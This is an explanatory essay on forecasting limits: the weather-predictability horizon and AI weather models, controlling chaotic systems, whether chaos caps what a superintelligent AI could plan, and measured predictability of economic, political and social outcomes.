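Zhang and colleagues made a much better estimate with ECMWF's forecasting model, which divided the atmosphere into boxes about 9 km wide. They chose six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, and ran ten 20-day forecasts from each. The starting states differed by as much as forecasters' real uncertainty about the atmosphere in one set of runs, and by a tenth as much in the other.

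With realistic uncertainty about the starting state, forecasts for the middle latitudes differed from one another as much as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days. With a tenth of that uncertainty, this took 14 to 15 days. For example, ECMWF's forecast from 15 days earlier missed a cold surge that hit northern Europe in early January 2016. A second run, whose starting state differed from the first by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States. The first run did not predict the American cold.

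The errors grew almost exactly as a short equation predicts:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The α term is ordinary exponential growth, and the factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as the error nears its maximum. The β term represents the error that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms keep adding, even when ε is zero. When β is above zero, even a forecast that starts with no measurable error fails after a finite time. If β were zero, every tenfold reduction in a small starting error would lengthen the forecast by the same number of days. But when Zhang and colleagues reduced the starting error in the equation to one part in ten billion, the curve was nearly identical to the one for a tenth of the usual uncertainty. They estimate that reducing the error more than tenfold would add perhaps only hours or minutes.

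The errors first appeared where it was raining, within a day of the start, and after three days they had spread throughout the middle latitudes. Small features became unpredictable much sooner than large ones:

| Width of feature | Horizon with a tenth of the usual starting error |
|---|---|
| Under 200 km | Less than 3 days |
| Under 400 km | Less than 5 days |
| Under 1,000 km | Less than 10 days |
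| Large midlatitude weather systems | About 15 days |

The estimate depends on the model behaving like the real atmosphere. A different American model with 3-kilometre boxes gave similar results, although the team could run only one pair of ten-day simulations with it. Zhang and colleagues think finer models would probably show faster error growth, in which case 15 days is too optimistic. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) responds to two other researchers, Žagar and Szunyogh, who questioned the method. Similar experiments elsewhere have given about 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

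### A month of skill, found afterwards

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) produced forecasts that stayed useful for about ten days longer than the longest of these midlatitude estimates. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI model trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, to predict the weather six hours ahead. GraphCast forecasts further ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next.

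Vonich and Hakim kept the model fixed and changed its starting state:

1. They ran a two-day forecast from the state of the atmosphere in ERA5.
2. They compared the forecast with the weather that followed.
3. They calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error and shifted all of them slightly in the direction that would reduce it. This is gradient descent, the same technique that engineers use to train AI models.
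4. After up to 100 rounds, they lengthened the forecast by three days and repeated the process.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year not in GraphCast's training data. The average error ten days ahead fell by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%.

For 61 of those starting times, they extended the process to 32 days. They measured skill by the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast's departures from normal weather with the actual departures and equals 1 for a perfect match. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful while this correlation stays above 0.6, which is a stricter standard than beating the long-run average. The adjusted forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days when predicting the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which is about 5 km up and is a standard measure of large weather patterns. Some statistically detectable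 skill remained at 33 days.

These predictions are *hindcasts*, forecasts for past dates that researchers run afterwards. An ordinary hindcast uses only an estimate of the starting state, so it is a reasonable guide to how a real forecast would have done. But no forecaster could have issued these predictions, because finding each starting state required the weather being predicted. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, describing the result as an existence proof and saying that finding such starting states in real time remains an open problem.

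The result shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for almost a month from some starting states. The changes needed to the starting state were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the measurements could not have ruled these states out. But the measurements also could not have distinguished them from the many others that fitted equally well.

The adjusted starting states may not have been closer to the truth. Changing the starting state can correct a mistake about the atmosphere, but it can also compensate for a mistake in GraphCast. To separate the two effects, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. If all the improvement had come from more accurate starting states, Pangu-Weather should have improved about as much as GraphCast. Some of its forecasts got worse, and its error fell by at most 21%, at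 four days, when GraphCast's fell by 62%.

The comparison slightly disadvantages Pangu-Weather, which could use only one of the two adjusted snapshots that GraphCast starts from and takes no data on vertical winds or rain. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim (2024) had earlier studied a single case in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*. They adjusted the start of a ten-day forecast that had missed the heatwave, and both models then predicted it. They concluded that model error was not an important part of the adjustments, but the larger sample did not support this conclusion.

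Some of the corrections probably fixed real errors in ERA5. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and separate evidence from weather balloons suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But when Vonich and Hakim applied the average correction to every forecast, the error fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the benefit came from changes specific to each date, which a forecaster would not know in advance. Brunstein, Lessig and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of optimal atmospheric predictability using machine learning-based forecasting models*, planned to compare adjusted states with independent observations over Europe, which would test more directly whether the corrections are real.

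Vonich and Hakim also argue that they did not simply fit the starting state to the answers, because they could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as the forecast had to match. This makes pure memorisation unlikely, although weather maps six hours apart are so alike that much of the information in them is repeated.

Lorenz's claim was about what happens when the starting state is slightly wrong, so the existence of a good starting state does not contradict it. Even under the strong butterfly effect, someone with perfect equations and the exactly correct starting state could predict the weather indefinitely. In GraphCast, too, small errors double about once a day after the first few days. Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic to fit more than 14 days, because longer forecasts needed ever finer adjustments to the starting state. Even 32-bit arithmetic carries about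 seven digits, which is more than any weather instrument can measure accurately.

### What the AI models leave out

Vonich and Hakim suggest that the real atmosphere may be predictable for at least a month at large scales, and that errors in small motions may affect the large patterns only weakly. GraphCast is poorly suited to testing this, because AI weather models do not reproduce the strong butterfly effect.

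Tobias Selz and George Craig discovered this in 2023. As Palmer recounts, they ran pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states, then made those differences a thousand times smaller. The tiny differences grew very fast at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig later found that AI models of several other designs also lacked this fast early growth.

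Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the gap to the training data. ERA5 leaves out small features, and AI models usually learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart, so the training data lack the small, fast motions in which errors grow fastest. The models learn a thunderstorm's average effect on the weather around it without having to track the storm itself.

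The team tested this explanation on Lorenz 96, a simplified system in which they could control exactly what data the AI received. Eight slow variables represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones represent small motions. The team trained 12 AI models of the same design on different selections of data. One model, trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. Another, trained on every variable at every step, reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

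Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. It has four separate networks, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues made longer forecasts with each network on its own. The anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, though with one-hour steps small differences between starting states grew much as they do in a physics-based model.

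The drop from 9.3 days to 2.0 is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 result. The one-hour network has to take 24 steps to forecast each day, and its own small mistakes may add up regardless of what happens to errors in the starting state. It also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. In physics-based models, early errors grow fastest where it is raining, but in this network they did not always do so. Hassanzadeh and colleagues avoid calling this the true butterfly effect. They also point out that disagreeing with a physics-based model does not necessarily make an AI model wrong.

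*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts at once with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales well. NeuralGCM, which combines physics equations with machine learning, failed most clearly. For features about 400 km across, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the expected spread, and the spread remained too small. The other three began with about the maximum possible spread at that scale, so the test showed little about how small errors would grow in them. The test was also limited to forecasts starting on a single date in June 2021.

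The atmosphere in 2020 contained thunderstorms that GraphCast could not represent, and some of them presumably altered the large weather patterns later. Vonich and Hakim's method could change only the starting state, so it may have altered that state to imitate the effects of storms that had not yet formed. This possibility weakens the case for a month-long horizon, because a forecaster could not make the same change without knowing about the storms in advance.

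Vonich and Hakim can reasonably reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. If small storms often redirected the large patterns unpredictably, it would be surprising that a model without those storms could be made to follow the patterns for four weeks in every season. Settling the matter would require finding starting states using only past observations and showing that they improve forecasts of later weather.

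### What forecasters can do in real time

Useful real-time forecasts of day-to-day weather, which use only the observations available when they are issued, reach about ten days ahead. Zhang and colleagues gave that figure for ECMWF's physics-based model in 2018, up from seven days 30 years earlier. In February 2025, ECMWF put into operation its own AI model, AIFS, which Garg and colleagues describe as the first operational machine-learning weather system.

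AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and run thousands of times faster, but they have not greatly extended this range. Their published scores usually come from hindcasts that start from ERA5, as in Garg and colleagues' comparison of ten AI models. The main results for large weather patterns, all using the 0.6 threshold, are:

| Forecast | Information about the starting state | Days of useful skill |
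|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based model | Observations available at the time | About 10 |
| The same model, in simulation | Starting uncertainty cut tenfold | 13–15 |
| Pangu-Weather, 24-hour steps | ERA5 | 9.3 |
| GraphCast, adjusted | ERA5, changed to fit the later weather | 27.5 |

The tests cover different dates and regions, so small differences between the rows mean little. In ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, the teams that beat the long-run average three and four weeks ahead were forecasting weekly conditions, not the weather on a particular day.

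Better AI designs alone may not extend forecasts much further. Garg and colleagues found that ten models with very different designs shared more than 60% of their error at eight days. All ten started from the same data, so errors in those data could contribute to the shared error, as could unpredictability in the weather itself. The models also underestimated record-breaking extremes, and the further an event exceeded anything in their training data, the more they underestimated it.

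### Whether the two-week limit stands

Two weeks is still the practical limit, because nobody has shown useful real-time forecasts of day-to-day midlatitude weather beyond that. Whether it is also a law of nature is unsettled. The best direct estimate of the limit, about 15 days, comes from physics-based models, but these may exaggerate how strongly small motions affect large ones. The best evidence against a limit near two weeks comes from an AI model that leaves out those small motions and was given information from after the forecast's start time.

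With a starting state ten times more accurate than today's, a superhuman forecaster could predict large weather patterns about two weeks ahead, three to five days further than forecasters can now. The gain would be similar whether the atmosphere has a strong butterfly effect or only ordinary chaos. With a starting state a thousand times more accurate, the limit would still be about 15 days under the strong butterfly effect. Under ordinary chaos, with errors doubling once a day, the forecaster would gain ten days and reach about 20. In that case, reaching 27.5 days would require starting errors about 185,000 times smaller than today's.

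Even that would apply only to large weather patterns. Vonich and Hakim's experiment used a version of GraphCast with grid points about 110 km apart at the equator, so the result doesn't show how far ahead a thunderstorm could be forecast for a particular town. Lorenz estimated that motions the size of a single cumulus cloud can be forecast only about an hour ahead.

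## What can still be foreseen past the horizon

Past the horizon, a forecaster still knows the baseline, or how often each outcome usually occurs, and this can be very useful. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down next year, but it can run a profitable business because it knows roughly how many will.

Chaos makes a system's exact state unpredictable in the long run, but other facts about the system can still be predicted. Suppose walls enclose Heninger's frictionless pinball table, so the ball bounces forever. After a thousand bounces, nobody can say where the ball is. But it still has its launch speed, because its energy is conserved, and it is still inside the walls. Someone who has watched for long enough also knows what share of its time the ball spends in each part of the table, and that share is a good estimate of the probability of finding it there at any later moment.

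Lorenz's three equations from 1963 behave similarly. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* plots the states the system passes through over a long run. These states form two lobes, and the system is usually in one or the other. A forecast from slightly wrong measurements soon fails to predict which lobe the system is in, but one of the variables always stays between about −20 and 20.

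Some parts of a system also change much more slowly than the rest, so their present values remain useful for longer in predicting its future. Some features of the inner planets' orbits change slowly in this way.

None of this works for every chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems the statistics change unpredictably over time, and in others they depend on how the system started. A long record of such a system may be a poor guide to its future. Even then, a few patterns may still hold, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy among eddies of different sizes. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find other such patterns that people have missed.

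### Two ways to predict a climate

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, defined a climate as the statistics of the weather over a long but finite period, and distinguished two questions about it. The first is how those statistics will change over time, for instance whether the next century will be colder than this one. The second is how they would differ under some changed condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. An answer to the second question is a *conditional forecast*, which predicts what will happen if a stated event or action occurs, without predicting whether it will occur.

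Seasonal forecasts try to predict how a season's average weather will differ from the long-run average. They are possible because sea surface temperature affects the weather but changes more slowly. Forecasters look up or simulate the weather that goes with the present pattern of sea temperatures, and use its average in place of the long-run average for the season. These forecasts have some skill for as long as the sea temperatures are predictable, which is up to a year in parts of the tropical Pacific.

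Past the horizon, the gain in forecast accuracy is often small. Suppose a town's average winter temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and a certain sea pattern raises the expected temperature by 0.5°C. The chance of a warmer-than-average winter then rises from 50% to 63%. A forecaster who knows this and forecasts 63% instead of 50% lowers the expected Brier score, a measure of forecast error, by about 7%.

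The sea pattern's effect is also hard to detect. As Lorenz noted, the weather varies far more within one sea pattern than the averages differ between patterns, so small samples are misleading. In the example town, the forecaster would need about 72 winters with the pattern and 72 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. For most patterns, the records don't include that many comparable winters, so forecasters rely on models to simulate them. More intelligence could help forecasters build better models or learn more from old records.

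Lorenz saw no single limit on how far ahead someone could predict a climate. Averages over one year might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, averages over ten years might be predictable twenty years ahead but not a hundred, and so on indefinitely. He also gave an example of a very easy long-range forecast, that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now. This forecast does extremely well against a baseline that averages the climate over many thousands of years, ice ages included.

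To answer the carbon dioxide question, climate scientists run a model for many simulated years with today's concentration, run it again with twice that, and compare the statistics. Neither run has to match the real weather on any date, so the two-week limit does not apply.

Other difficulties limit predictions of how the climate would respond to a change. A model fitted to today's climate may be wrong about a very different one, and Lorenz warned against trusting such models for ice ages, because all the standard weather measurements come from a warm period. The climate might also have two or more states that can each last for a very long time, and a model run that stayed in one of them would reveal little about the others. Lorenz also concluded that the easier it is to predict a climate's course over time, the harder it is to predict its response to a change. If the coming century is predictably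 unusual, a simulation of it is a poor sample of the long-run climate, and the researcher needs a longer simulation.

### Steering a chaotic system

A forecaster who can act on a chaotic system as well as observe it may be able to make it predictable, possibly with very little force.

The standard method comes from Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*. It uses the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles. If the system were exactly on one of these cycles, it would repeat the same motion forever, as a pencil balanced exactly on its point would stay upright. Any small deviation grows, so the system never stays on a cycle for long, but as it wanders it comes close to each of them again and again. The method has four steps:

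1. Record the system for a while, find some of its unstable cycles and choose a desirable one. This does not require knowing the system's equations.
2. Work out from the record how quickly deviations from that cycle grow, and how the cycle shifts when someone slightly adjusts a control, such as a voltage.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to the cycle.
4. Measure the deviation and adjust the control just enough to cancel it by the next time round. Repeat this on every cycle.

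In the simplest case, the cycle is a single value that the system would keep forever. Suppose that a deviation u is multiplied by λ at each step, and that adjusting the control by p moves the balance point by gp. The next deviation will be gp + λ(u − gp). Setting this to zero gives the adjustment:

p = λu / ((λ − 1)g)

For example, suppose a pond's fish population, as a fraction of the pond's capacity, changes from x one week to 3.9x(1 − x) the next. Left alone, the population swings unpredictably between about 10% and 97% of capacity. It would stay constant at 74.4%, but any small deviation from that level grows by a factor of 1.9 each week and switches between above and below. The pond's manager can slightly alter the growth factor of 3.9 by feeding the fish more or less.

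One week the population is 0.005 above the balance point. According to the formula, the manager should raise the growth factor by 0.05, to 3.95. The next week's deviation is about 0.0002, compared with 0.0096 if the manager had done nothing. So a change of little more than 1% in the growth factor determines whether the population holds steady or swings across almost its whole range.

Small nudges are enough to change a chaotic system's behaviour because the system is so sensitive. In a system that is not chaotic, a nudge generally has to be about as large as the change it is meant to produce (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000, *The control of chaos*). Ott and colleagues suggest building chaos into some machines on purpose, so that an operator could switch between very different kinds of behaviour without rebuilding the machine.

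The manager does not need to see far ahead, either. Keeping the population within 0.1 of the balance point for a year without intervening would require setting the starting number correctly to about three parts in 10¹⁶. Weekly adjustments based on counts accurate to 0.001 keep the population within about 0.002 of the balance point for as long as they continue, because each new count replaces the last one before its error has had time to grow.

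The system can take a long time to come close to the cycle, and smaller nudges mean a longer wait. Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a simple chaotic system. For that map, their formula implies that making the largest allowed nudge ten times smaller makes the average wait about 15 times longer.

A chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes can also shorten the wait for it to reach a target state, since a well-chosen nudge can send it that way. In one case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), a system that would typically have taken 10 billion time units to reach the target by itself took about 10 time units with small nudges. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues were the first to steer a real system this way, in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (1992).

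### Where steering fails

By 2000, experimenters had controlled chaos in lasers, electronic circuits, a chemical reaction, a magnetic ribbon and a rabbit's heart. In each case, they could measure the system often, had a control to adjust, and knew or could learn how the system responded to a small adjustment.

Feedback also has to be fast. If the fish counts reached the manager four weeks late, the manager would have to predict the present population from the old count, and the same counting error would leave deviations 13 times as large. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the method for systems that move too fast for the equipment by calculating each nudge one or more cycles before applying it. A controller therefore needs only enough foresight to cover the delay between measuring and acting.

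Random disturbances can also push the system too far from the cycle for the permitted nudges to bring it back, and the controller then has to wait for another close approach. In Ott and colleagues' simulations with noise, the system stayed near its target most of the time, with occasional bursts of chaotic motion. The method is useless if these bursts are frequent, but they were less frequent when the noise was weaker.

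Systems that extend over a large space, such as turbulent fluids, are much harder to control. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues described how to control patterns in such systems as an open question. The atmosphere is a turbulent fluid, and nobody has a means of acting on all of it. AI Impacts counts cloud seeding as partial control of the weather, but notes that controlling the weather would require daily adjustments as new uncertainties grew. If the adjustments stopped, the weather would soon become as unpredictable as before.

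In practice, engineers more often avoid chaos than control it. Van Nostrand and Altair (2024), in *Quick look*, checked the commonly cited applications of chaos theory and found a few successes but mostly dead ends. A follow-up, *Applications of Chaos* (2024), found that engineers can make a more modest use of the theory, to decide what not to build. Hastings Greer, a trebuchet enthusiast interviewed for the piece, said that a trebuchet (a catapult powered by a falling weight) will not win competitions if simulating it means following a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, long enough for errors to double many times. In a small Twitter poll, six of 36 engineers had used chaos theory to explain to a boss that something was impossible, and five of those six had succeeded.

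### Does chaos limit what an AI could do?

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do, as well as what it can predict. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. Most people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an AI could not play it any better. In chess, computers have been better than the best human since 1997. But no intelligence could plan a pinball shot well if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back, a limit Heninger and Johnson call a low ceiling on skill.

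The argument that chaos limits an AI's foresight is serious because many skills depend on predicting what will happen after each possible action, and in a chaotic system even much better measurements extend such predictions only a little. In the story of the AI that steers a long chain of events with a single remark, the argument implies that the plan will fail because somewhere along the chain the next event will depend on something chaotic.

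Parts of the brain can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson estimate that errors in a simulation of those parts would multiply in less than a second. If they are right, an AI could not plan how to persuade someone by rehearsing the conversation on an exact copy of that person's brain and choosing the words that worked best.

Critics, mostly in online replies, accept the pinball calculation but say it has little to do with skill at pinball, because it describes a ball that nobody touches and players have flippers. Heninger himself describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and keep it out of the parts of the table where it would bounce unpredictably. They need to predict only one shot at a time, so they would have little reason to play differently if physics allowed forecasts of 120 bounces instead of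 12.

The critics say a capable planner chooses plans that work however the unpredictable events turn out. Nobody can predict months ahead where a hurricane will come ashore, but a government can reduce the damage by changing the insurance rules that encourage people to build on exposed coasts. The critics add that people face the same chaos and still landed on the Moon, so an argument that chaos makes AI weak would also imply that people could not have landed there.

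How much the limit on foresight matters depends on the planner's other options. Suppose a gamble pays 100 if a storm comes and nothing otherwise, the chance of a storm is 50%, and a safe plan pays 90 either way. Without foresight, the planner takes the safe plan and gets 90. With perfect foresight, it would gamble only when a storm was coming and average 95, just 5 more. If the safe plan paid 50, the planner would average 50 without foresight and 75 with it, a difference of 25.

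The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often a good safe plan exists, and neither has measured this. Heninger and Johnson can point out that a planner often can't choose which chaotic system it faces, and sometimes lacks fast feedback or a way to control it. Other people may be steering the same system, and they can cancel the planner's small nudges or make their own choices unpredictable by tossing a coin. The critics can point to how much people already achieve without long forecasts. Salespeople and con artists, for instance, persuade people without simulating anyone's neurons.

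AI Impacts and its critics agree about more than the tone of the replies suggests. AI Impacts accepts that people can sometimes control chaos or engineer it out of a system, that fewer systems are truly unpredictable than are chaotic, and that even unpredictable people might be controllable. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman claim that people helped by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligent AI. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. The critics do not claim that anything could predict a pinball's path through dozens of bounces, or that one small push could steer events far into the future without further corrections.

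The critics are right that a limit on predicting an untouched pinball does not limit a player's score. But their point concerns an AI's power and does little to extend its foresight. A safe plan works because it does not depend on knowing what the unpredictable parts of the world will do, so an AI could be very good at getting what it wanted and still be unable to foresee most of the later side effects. It could see further only where it kept control. The fish manager, for example, can say what the population will be in a year because the manager intends to keep it at that level.

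### Knowing the odds without knowing the outcome

An agent can use a conditional forecast of statistics to learn how its own act will change the chance of a harm, even if the harm itself lies far past the horizon. Suppose a town is thinking of lowering its flood wall to improve the view. The river rises above the present wall in 1% of years and would rise above the lower one in 5%. If each year is independent of the others, lowering the wall would raise the chance of at least one flood over the next 30 years from 26% to 79%. Neither the town's engineer nor a superhuman forecaster could predict the year of a flood or whose house it will destroy, but both could foresee this increase in risk.

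Most of an act's chaotic effects give no reason to change a forecast. When an engineer drives to work, the car stirs the air, and this may change which storms form a month later. But the engineer has no reason to think the drive makes storms more common, so the estimated odds of a flood stay the same.

Greater intelligence could help a good deal with forecasts like the one about the wall. A better forecaster might notice that an act raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 1.1%, where people would see no effect. Its forecasts would be limited by the quality of its models and data and the stability of the statistics, none of which imposes a horizon of two weeks or 12 bounces. An agent may therefore know decades ahead that its act makes harm more likely, even if it can't say which harm will occur or to whom.

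## How predictable social outcomes have proved

Weather forecasts use known equations for how air moves, but no agreed equations exist for an economy, an election or a person's life, so nobody can calculate a Lyapunov exponent for them. Researchers can still measure predictability horizons for them, because that takes only a record of forecasts and a baseline to compare the forecasts with.

The lack of equations for social outcomes makes it harder to say what a better forecaster could do. Meteorologists can estimate the limit for weather by seeing how quickly runs of a good model diverge from nearly identical starting conditions. For most social questions, no model is good enough for this test. A measured horizon therefore shows only how far ahead existing forecasters can see, and a better forecaster might see much further.

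### The economy and world politics

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, developed tests for how far ahead an economic forecast beats the long-run average. Across the countries they studied, forecasts of GDP growth typically beat that average only up to two quarters ahead. These forecasts were averages of several forecasters' predictions, which economists generally regard as very accurate.

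Forecasts of consumer prices were useful up to about three quarters ahead, but the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, warns that this does not show that inflation is easier to predict than growth, because the result depends on how economists define the rate. Year-on-year inflation three quarters from now covers four quarters, one of which has already happened. If inflation varied equally and independently across the four, knowing the past quarter would cut the mean squared error by 25%, even for a forecaster who knew nothing about the other three.

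These horizons may be short partly because economists have short records to learn from. According to *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, how much a forecast improves on simply predicting the average depends partly on how precisely the forecaster can estimate the model behind it.

Political forecasts also get worse with lead time. For his project *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists about events up to five years ahead. How fast their accuracy fell depended on the region, the period and the subject. They had trouble beating base rates on leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators.

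The project also included a few much longer forecasts, which nobody could fully score until 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The baseline gave every case the same probability, the rate at which the event actually happened, which no one could have known in advance.

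| Question | Years ahead | Baseline Brier score | Forecasters' Brier score | Approximate skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | None |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 45% |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 30% |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 35% |
| Border changes | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 35% |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 10% |

Forecasts therefore still showed some skill 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better. At 25 years their Brier score was 0.05, half the baseline's. They had given an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters, and errors on border questions grew 2.5 times faster with lead time.

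This evidence is limited, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups forecast them. A baseline that gave higher odds to countries with known weapons programmes would have been harder to beat. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they accept that the questions were easy and the period calm. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that long-range political forecasting is impossible. Few other long-range forecasts can be used to check them. Open Philanthropy points out that many old ones are too vague to score or depend on information that is no longer available.

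Forecasts are also hard to judge because history happens only once. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Nobody can tell from one outcome which group was closer to the true risk.

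### Running history more than once

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same small music market several times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their choices to measure each song's quality.

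The other participants could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site assigned them at random to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. If quality determined success, the same songs should have become hits in every world.

People in each "world" could see how often others in that world had downloaded each song, while a separate group chose without seeing any counts. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the separate group. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

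A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one at random, with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. At the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. But if 70 of the first 100 listeners choose the same song, its final share will probably be within five percentage points of 70%. Watching the first hundred listeners would therefore greatly improve a forecast, although studying the songs beforehand would not help.

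False popularity counts can have a similar effect. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have inherent limits on prediction, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This slightly overstates their result, because the eight worlds contained similar but different listeners. A forecaster who knew every listener's taste and order of arrival might have been able to predict the hits. The experiment does rule out predicting them accurately from the quality of the songs and the general makeup of the audience, which is all a record company could hope to know.

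### Separating the forecaster's error from chance

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to work out how much of a forecast's error is the forecaster's fault. They used R², the percentage by which a forecast's mean squared error falls below that of always predicting the average. It is therefore a measure of skill, with the average as the baseline. Let S be how successful something is and Q everything about it that a forecaster could know beforehand. The best possible score is then

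R² = 1 − E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S)

The numerator is how much success still varies, on average, among things identical in every knowable respect. The best possible R² is 1 if those things all do equally well, and 0 if they vary as much as everything else does.

Martin and colleagues first measured how well forecasting works in practice. They took 852 million tweets with links from February 2015 and tried to predict how many times other users would share each one. A model given only a tweet's content had an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2, and adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42. Further information added almost nothing. On a smaller set of tweets with more complete data, the best R² was 0.48.

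To estimate how accurate predictions could get, the team simulated a network of 7 million users in which everyone who shared a post passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They ran the simulation 1,000 times from each of 8 million starting conditions to measure how much the results varied between identical starts. With perfect knowledge of the post and the user who started it, R² was 0.93 if all posts were equally infectious. It fell to 0.60 in a case where infectiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, probably because the more infectious posts sometimes spread very widely and sometimes hardly at all. Small errors in estimating infectiousness lowered R² further.

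These ceilings depend on the simulation's assumption that users share posts at random, which makes each decision unpredictable by definition. A real user shares a post for reasons, such as having just argued with a friend about the same subject, and a forecaster who knew those reasons could beat the simulated ceiling. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that their network is far simpler than the real one and that R² is sensitive to a few extreme cases.

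Forecasts of online popularity are much more accurate when they include early results, as in the model of the two songs. Martin and colleagues excluded early results because they wanted to know whether anyone could predict a success in advance.

### Predicting individual lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a large test of whether researchers could predict what would happen to particular people. The 160 teams received data on 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, with 12,942 variables for each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could see these outcomes for half of the families,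 which made predicting the rest easier than forecasting with no outcomes to learn from.

The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model scored only slightly worse using four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a close proxy, at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

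A forecast with a low R² can still be useful, especially for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that 6% of the families with known outcomes had been evicted, while 21% had a main carer who had been laid off, which makes the R² values for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose a forecaster picks out a tenth of families whose risk of eviction is 24%, when the risk for everyone else is 4%. Knowing about this sixfold difference could be very useful to a housing charity, but the R² is only about 0.06.

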